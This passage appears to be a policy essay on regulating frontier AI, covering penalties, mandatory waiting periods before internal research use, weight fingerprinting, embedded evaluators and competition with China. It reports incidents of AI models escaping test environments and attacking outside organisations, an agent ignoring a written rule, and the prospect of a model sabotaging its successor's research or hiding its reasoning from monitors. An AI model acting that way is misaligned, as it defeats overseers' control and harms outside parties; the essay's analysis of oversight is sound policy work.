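The penalties are also small for companies of this size. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which a developer with $500 million in yearly revenue, just enough to count as large, earns in about 18 hours. New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for repeat violations, as Latham & Watkins notes for Illinois. The EU's maximum for the same company is at least 15 times California's and rises with revenue. People harmed by a model can't sue under the New York or Illinois acts, according to Wilson Sonsini, so they have to rely on older law, such as negligence, and prove that the model caused their injury.

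Larger penalties would improve the incentive, but a company can't pay more than it owns. If a model helps someone kill thousands of people, the damages could exceed the developer's entire value, and compensation wouldn't undo the deaths. So the case for acting afterwards is strongest for faults that do limited harm and leave the developer able to pay.

Amodei thinks transparency is no longer enough, because Mythos showed that the cyber risk is real and biological risks may follow. He wants outside testing to be mandatory and the government to be able to block a model that poses unacceptable risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that speeds up the other three. His company already does much of this testing, so he might gain if his competitors had to do it too. He also wants protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, which is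 reasonable given what happened to Fable 5 the same month.

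## Would a required waiting period give overseers enough time?

Programmers at Larch's developer had been using the model for nearly seven months before its first sale. A law that delays only the sale would not delay this internal use. Some recent proposals therefore impose the delay earlier, before developers can use a new model to help build the next one.

### What can go wrong before a release

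METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) warns that before a powerful model is released, staff could misuse it, the model could act against its developer's wishes, and a thief could steal the weights even if nobody was running them. METR accepts that testing before release can prevent many harms, but it recommends forecasting a model's abilities before training, testing for dangerous ones earlier, and protecting the weights throughout.

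The incidents of summer 2026 support this. One of the two OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased, and the other was running without its usual guardrails. They were loose on the internet for several days before OpenAI realised, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*. Anthropic then looked for similar cases and found that Claude models had broken into three organisations from supposedly sealed test environments. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compared such incidents to a new aeroplane crashing during a test flight onto people who weren't passengers.

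Transformer also describes a danger that would be harder to notice. A capable model that writes research code could damage its successor by altering a few numbers, hiding inconvenient results or leading researchers to pursue unproductive ideas. This worry is about future models, but companies aren't obviously ready for it. The researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning say that developers often haven't put internal safeguards in place (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*).

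The break-ins happened during tests similar to those overseers would run during a waiting period. A model can therefore do harm before its release, so testers need a closed environment that it can't get out of. AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?* objects that audits and outside evaluators would not fix the engineering that failed in July.

### Anthropic's fourteen days

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei outlined a possible law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators working inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and limits on the pace of progress at the frontier. He also described what Anthropic had already done voluntarily.

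The speed limit concerns recursive self-improvement, in which each AI model helps build a better one. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei thinks today's models can't build their successors without people but may be able to soon. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research aimed at developing future models, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Safety, security and alignment work is exempt. Anthropic may lengthen the wait later.

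The 14-day wait restricts only research. The developer's programmers could use Larch to repair the company's billing software on 9 February but couldn't use it to help design Larch 2 until 16 February. The developer could sell Larch throughout the wait.

Amodei wants Congress to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days. He compares it to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. A qualified agency could extend the wait, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If the clock starts when training ends, Larch's wait would finish on 3 April or 3 May, before its beta test opens on 1 June, so the law would not change the ten-minute gap between the end of the beta test and release.

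Anthropic has separately paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. This pause does delay sales, and it has no end date. The company also delayed the full internal deployment of one model, and it moved pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model back by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. The delay let the company move staff to security work, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

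### Permission instead of a fixed wait

In June, Amodei proposed compulsory outside testing, modelled on aviation regulation. It would cover models trained with more than a set amount of computation. The tester could be a government agency, like the FAA, or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. The government could block a release or reverse one.

This plan sets no fixed waiting period. A model that passed every test might go on sale after three weeks, and one that kept failing might never be released. Amodei's November outline would also require companies to assess risks before training an advanced model or using it internally, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Governments could stop the training of models that reach certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety.

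A related bill already in Congress, the FRONTIER Act from Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte, would require reports on the risks of internal use, create an emergency power to shut models down, and license only companies with very large revenue and AI spending. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #179 Part 2* that enforcement would rest with one under secretary at the Commerce Department. The bill would permanently override state laws in the area, so nobody else could enforce it if that official had no interest in doing so.

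Licensing also has opponents in the White House. Sriram Krishnan, a departing adviser on AI, said that Trump would never set up an agency that required "a team of lawyers before you can get a model out" (quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #176 Part 2*). Anthropic's position is less clear than Amodei's essays suggest. The critic Nathan Calvin wrote a list of complaints about the company, which Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Calvin said that a draft bill Anthropic shared with Congress appeared to make it extremely hard for the government to block a model. He also said that the company's compliance framework contains no binding rules on internal deployment. Amodei disputed parts of the list in a long reply to Calvin.

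Jacob Brinton, who compared Anthropic's internal and public models, proposes a rule with no waiting period. In *If it's not safe for the public*, he argues that developers should be allowed to use only publicly released models for their internal AI research. He argues that the current lag between internal use and public release hides progress from the public and intensifies the race between companies. He also thinks his rule would do little damage to their revenue.

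| Proposal | What it delays | When the clock starts | Who can extend it | What is exempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14 days | Research on future models | End of training | Anthropic | Safety, security and alignment work |
| Proposed law, 60 to 90 days | Research on future models | Presumably the end of training | A qualified agency | Presumably safety work |
| Anthropic's release pause | General release of new frontier models | Already running | Anthropic | Models already on sale |
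| Amodei's June plan | Release | No clock, a model waits for its tests | The government, by blocking release | Models below the computing threshold |
| Brinton's rule | Internal AI research | No clock, the ban ends at public release | The developer, by releasing later | Models already public |

### Who starts the clock?

The end of training is a poor starting point for a legally required waiting period, because only the developer knows when it happens. A developer could finish a model on 2 February, tell the regulator it finished on 2 January, and appear to have waited a month. The end of Anthropic's own training delay is just as private. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough to continue.

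Under Anna Wang's proposal of November 2026, the waiting period would begin when the developer files a fingerprint of the model's weights with an auditor. The fingerprint is a short string of characters that a standard program calculates from the file of weights. Changing even one weight produces a completely different string. Nobody can reconstruct the weights from the string, so the auditor can keep it without creating a new risk that the weights will be stolen.

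If Larch's developer files on 2 February, a 60-day wait ends on 3 April. On that day the auditor recalculates the fingerprint from the files on the company's servers. If it matches the one filed, the weights haven't changed since February and have waited the full 60 days. The developer can't backdate the filing, and filing late only makes it wait longer.

But a match doesn't show what the developer did with the model in the meantime, or whether it was using another model it never filed. Someone has to be able to inspect the company's computers to find that out.

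Even small changes to a model alter its fingerprint, including rounding the weights to save memory and making repairs that improve safety. If every new fingerprint restarts a 60-day waiting period, a developer that finds a fault on day 50 has a reason not to fix it. If small changes don't restart the waiting period, somebody has to decide what counts as small, and a company could pass off a substantial improvement as a repair. A workable rule might let the auditor approve repairs without a restart, provided that the developer repeats any tests the repairs could affect.

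### How much testing fits into the wait?

Anthropic's 14-day wait contains ten working days. The EU's code of practice calls at least 20 working days appropriate for most serious risks, and an industry standard called AEF-1 states that evaluators often need at least 20 for a substantially new system. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a survey by miclchen, quotes both and describes METR's evaluation of GPT-5. METR got access on 10 July 2025, worked for about three weeks, and shared preliminary results on 1 August, six days before the release. At that pace, Anthropic's wait would have ended eight days before METR had preliminary results.

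The legal proposal allows more. Suppose evaluators need five working days to arrange secure access to Larch, 20 to test it and five to write up the results:

5 + 20 + 5 = 30 working days, or 42 calendar days

That fits into 60 days. If they find a serious fault, the developer might need ten working days to repair it, and the evaluators another 20 to repeat the tests:

30 + 10 + 20 = 60 working days, or 84 calendar days

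A 60-day wait is enough if the first round of testing finds nothing serious, and a 90-day wait leaves six days to spare if that round finds one fault that engineers can repair quickly. Neither wait leaves much margin, since some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities reportedly took two months to find and METR's study of Anthropic took 11 weeks. The power to extend the wait matters most when studies take that long.

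Frequent new models also reduce the time overseers have for each one. If a company finishes a model every 45 days and each must wait 90 days before release, two are always waiting. A team that can examine only one at a time then has 45 days for each, half the required wait. A schedule like this could easily happen, since Anthropic's Models 2, 3 and 4 finished training a month or two apart.

A fixed wait is wasted as testing time if nobody tests during it. Anthropic's 14 days could pass with the model sitting on a disk. Amodei's answer is that even a short delay stops a new model from going straight to work on its successor. Suppose a company needs 60 days to build each model once it can use the previous one for research:

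| Wait | Days per model | Models per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 6.1 |
| 14 days | 74 | 4.9 |
| 60 days | 120 | 3.0 |
| 90 days | 150 | 2.4 |

An empty wait can thus slow the cycle, by a lot if the wait is long. But these figures hold only if all research stops during the wait. In practice the company would continue its research with older models, so the slowdown would be smaller, and smaller still if those models were nearly as good as the new one.

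A waiting period would be more useful if testing were compulsory during it. The developer would have to give evaluators the model on the first day, and the agency could extend the wait if the evaluators needed more time. Amodei's outline includes both compulsory testing and a wait, but Congress could pass one without the other.

### Is it safety research?

Safety work is exempt, so a developer has to decide what counts as safety work. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic makes this decision itself. The blogger, who uses AI coding agents daily, compares the 14-day promise to a written rule that one of those agents ignored twice.

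Even an honest company would struggle to separate safety work from ordinary research. Suppose Larch writes a program that finds wrong answers in medical training data. Removing those answers makes Larch 2 less likely to give dangerous advice, which sounds like safety work, but it also makes Larch 2 better at medicine. A developer that wanted to keep using its best model could describe much of its ordinary research as safety work.

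It seems better for Congress to keep the exemption for safety research and have the company log every research job that uses the new model, with a reason, so that an outsider can check a sample. The outsider would need to understand the work and have access to the company's systems. Banning safety research with the new model as well would remove the loophole, but it would be a serious loss, because the wait exists partly so that people can study the model, and the newest model may be the best tool for finding its own faults.

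### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei proposed such an outsider in September, when *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower progress. Each frontier company would give a team from another organisation permanent access much like an employee's. The team would report incidents and check whether the company followed its stated training and safety practices, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* explains. Evaluators already inside when training ends don't need a week to arrange access, and they can watch for faults while the model is still training. They could also confirm the dates that people without access can't.

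Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. OpenAI's agreements of 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire give evaluators some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. These include checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff. Apollo will examine four claims:

1. Training gave the models no incentive to work against their developer.
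2. Demanding tests do not provoke such behaviour.
3. The models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. If a model reasoned about it, somebody could detect the reasoning.

A quick look at a finished model isn't enough to test the third claim, because the evidence is in months of internal records. Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, partly to monitor training runs.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. As written, these terms are better than METR's terms with Anthropic, which let Anthropic remove anything.

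The rule about staff conversations is more restrictive. Apollo can't publish what it learns from them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a weekend and the logs don't show it, Apollo needs OpenAI's confirmation to publish it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can tell readers about the refusal and how it limits Apollo's conclusions, but not what the engineer said.

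Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to do this. But he argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access, and reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he extends the criticism to the industry. He thinks even well-meaning companies hold back because they have trade secrets to protect and full access is expensive and annoying to provide. He also worries that a company determined to do the minimum could satisfy a requirement for risk reports without revealing much.

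There may also be too few suitable evaluators. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* describes METR as having a monopoly on trust. If every frontier company had to host a team, METR couldn't staff them all, and less experienced organisations would have to do some of the work.

These evaluators can make good use of the time before a release, but they can't delay it. If Apollo finds in week ten that a model has been hiding its reasoning, OpenAI can still put the model on sale that afternoon. Under a law with a waiting period, the agency could extend the wait because of the finding. Outside evaluations and waiting periods depend on each other more than the separate debates about them suggest.

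### Earlier or later?

A delayed release can make oversight worse if the developer keeps working with the model in private. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against delaying public release without also delaying development and internal deployment. Customers, researchers and officials would be looking at an old model while the company used a better one to build the next. Anthropic's measures partly address this concern, since the company delayed a training run and one internal deployment as well as general release. How fully they address it depends on the length of each delay, which Anthropic decides.

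Brinton's rule would lead developers to release models earlier. Larch's developer would have to either do without the model in its research for seven months or release it sooner. If the model makes researchers much more productive, the company has a strong reason to release it as soon as it can, perhaps by cutting the beta from three months to two weeks. The public would learn of the model earlier, but the model would have had less testing.

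Amodei's proposed law gives the developer no reason to hurry the release, because selling the model doesn't end the waiting period. Anthropic's pause and the June plan directly delay the release.

Brinton argues in the title of a post that a model too unsafe for the public is too unsafe for AI research. This is right for some dangers and may even understate the problem, because a model that quietly sabotages code could do more damage inside its developer than as a public chatbot. The argument is less convincing for cyberattacks, because the public includes criminals, while a company can choose which employees use a model and watch what they do. Anthropic kept Mythos from general release until June while it built better safeguards. Under Brinton's rule, it would have had to either release the model without them or go months without using it for AI research.

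The rule would also need a strict definition of "publicly released". Otherwise, a developer could offer Larch at $1 million a request, or sell a weaker version and use the full one in its laboratory. The second possibility matters because the early internal version of Anthropic's Model 3 was better at AI research than the one customers got. Brinton accepts that his rule wouldn't slow progress enough by itself.

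A legislator could combine the ideas by requiring 60 days of testing, then public release, and only then research use. This would prevent the rush, but a model that could never be released safely could never be used for research, including research into making it safe, unless that work remained exempt.

### Rivals at home and in China

Amodei estimates that the leading American developers are seldom more than a few months ahead of one another, or more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If a wait stopped progress completely, 14 days would use up 4% to 8% of that lead over China, and 90 days would use up a quarter to a half. Repeated with every model, the 90-day wait would use up the whole lead after two to four models. The actual loss should be smaller because research continues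 with older models, but it isn't zero. The lead may also be smaller than Amodei thinks. A Mozilla report put the gap between leading closed American models and open-weight ones, many of them Chinese, at just over four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*.

A company that waits alone also risks falling behind its American competitors. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. In this respect, a law would be better than a voluntary promise because it would make every American company wait, but it wouldn't bind Chinese companies. Amodei proposes keeping advanced chips out of China while seeking an agreement on safety, but neither government has been receptive. Trump rejected the September call for a slowdown, and China's state-run Global Times described it as an attempt to preserve American dominance,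 according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

Krishnan said that holding models back for several weeks would probably be bad for American innovation. Mowshowitz replied that he was worried about much worse outcomes. They disagree mostly about how likely a disaster is, so a better estimate of the harm from waiting won't settle the disagreement.

### Would the rules protect large companies?

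Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that Amodei's rules would let established companies with many lawyers write the law and keep others out. He also objects that Amodei writes at length about making AI trustworthy but says nothing about the officials who could switch it off. The June essay did call for protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions, but that is far from a working safeguard.

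Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute believes many of the companies' safety concerns are sincere. But he told Tom's Hardware that they are commercially vulnerable to cheaper rivals, which gives them another reason to want restrictions. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues more broadly that fear of superintelligence is leading to decisions that concentrate the industry and make it less open.

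How much a rule burdens small companies depends on the rule. Audits and embedded evaluators require staff, secure offices and legal work, and a large company can spread those costs over more revenue. A ban on research use costs less to obey, because the company only has to keep the new model out of certain work and can still sell it. Blocking the sale is much harder on a small company. If it spends $2 million a day and has one product, it will spend $180 million during a 90-day block before its first customer pays, while a large rival still earns money from its older models. Thresholds based on computing power or revenue can spare small companies, but they could also exempt one that builds a dangerous model cheaply.
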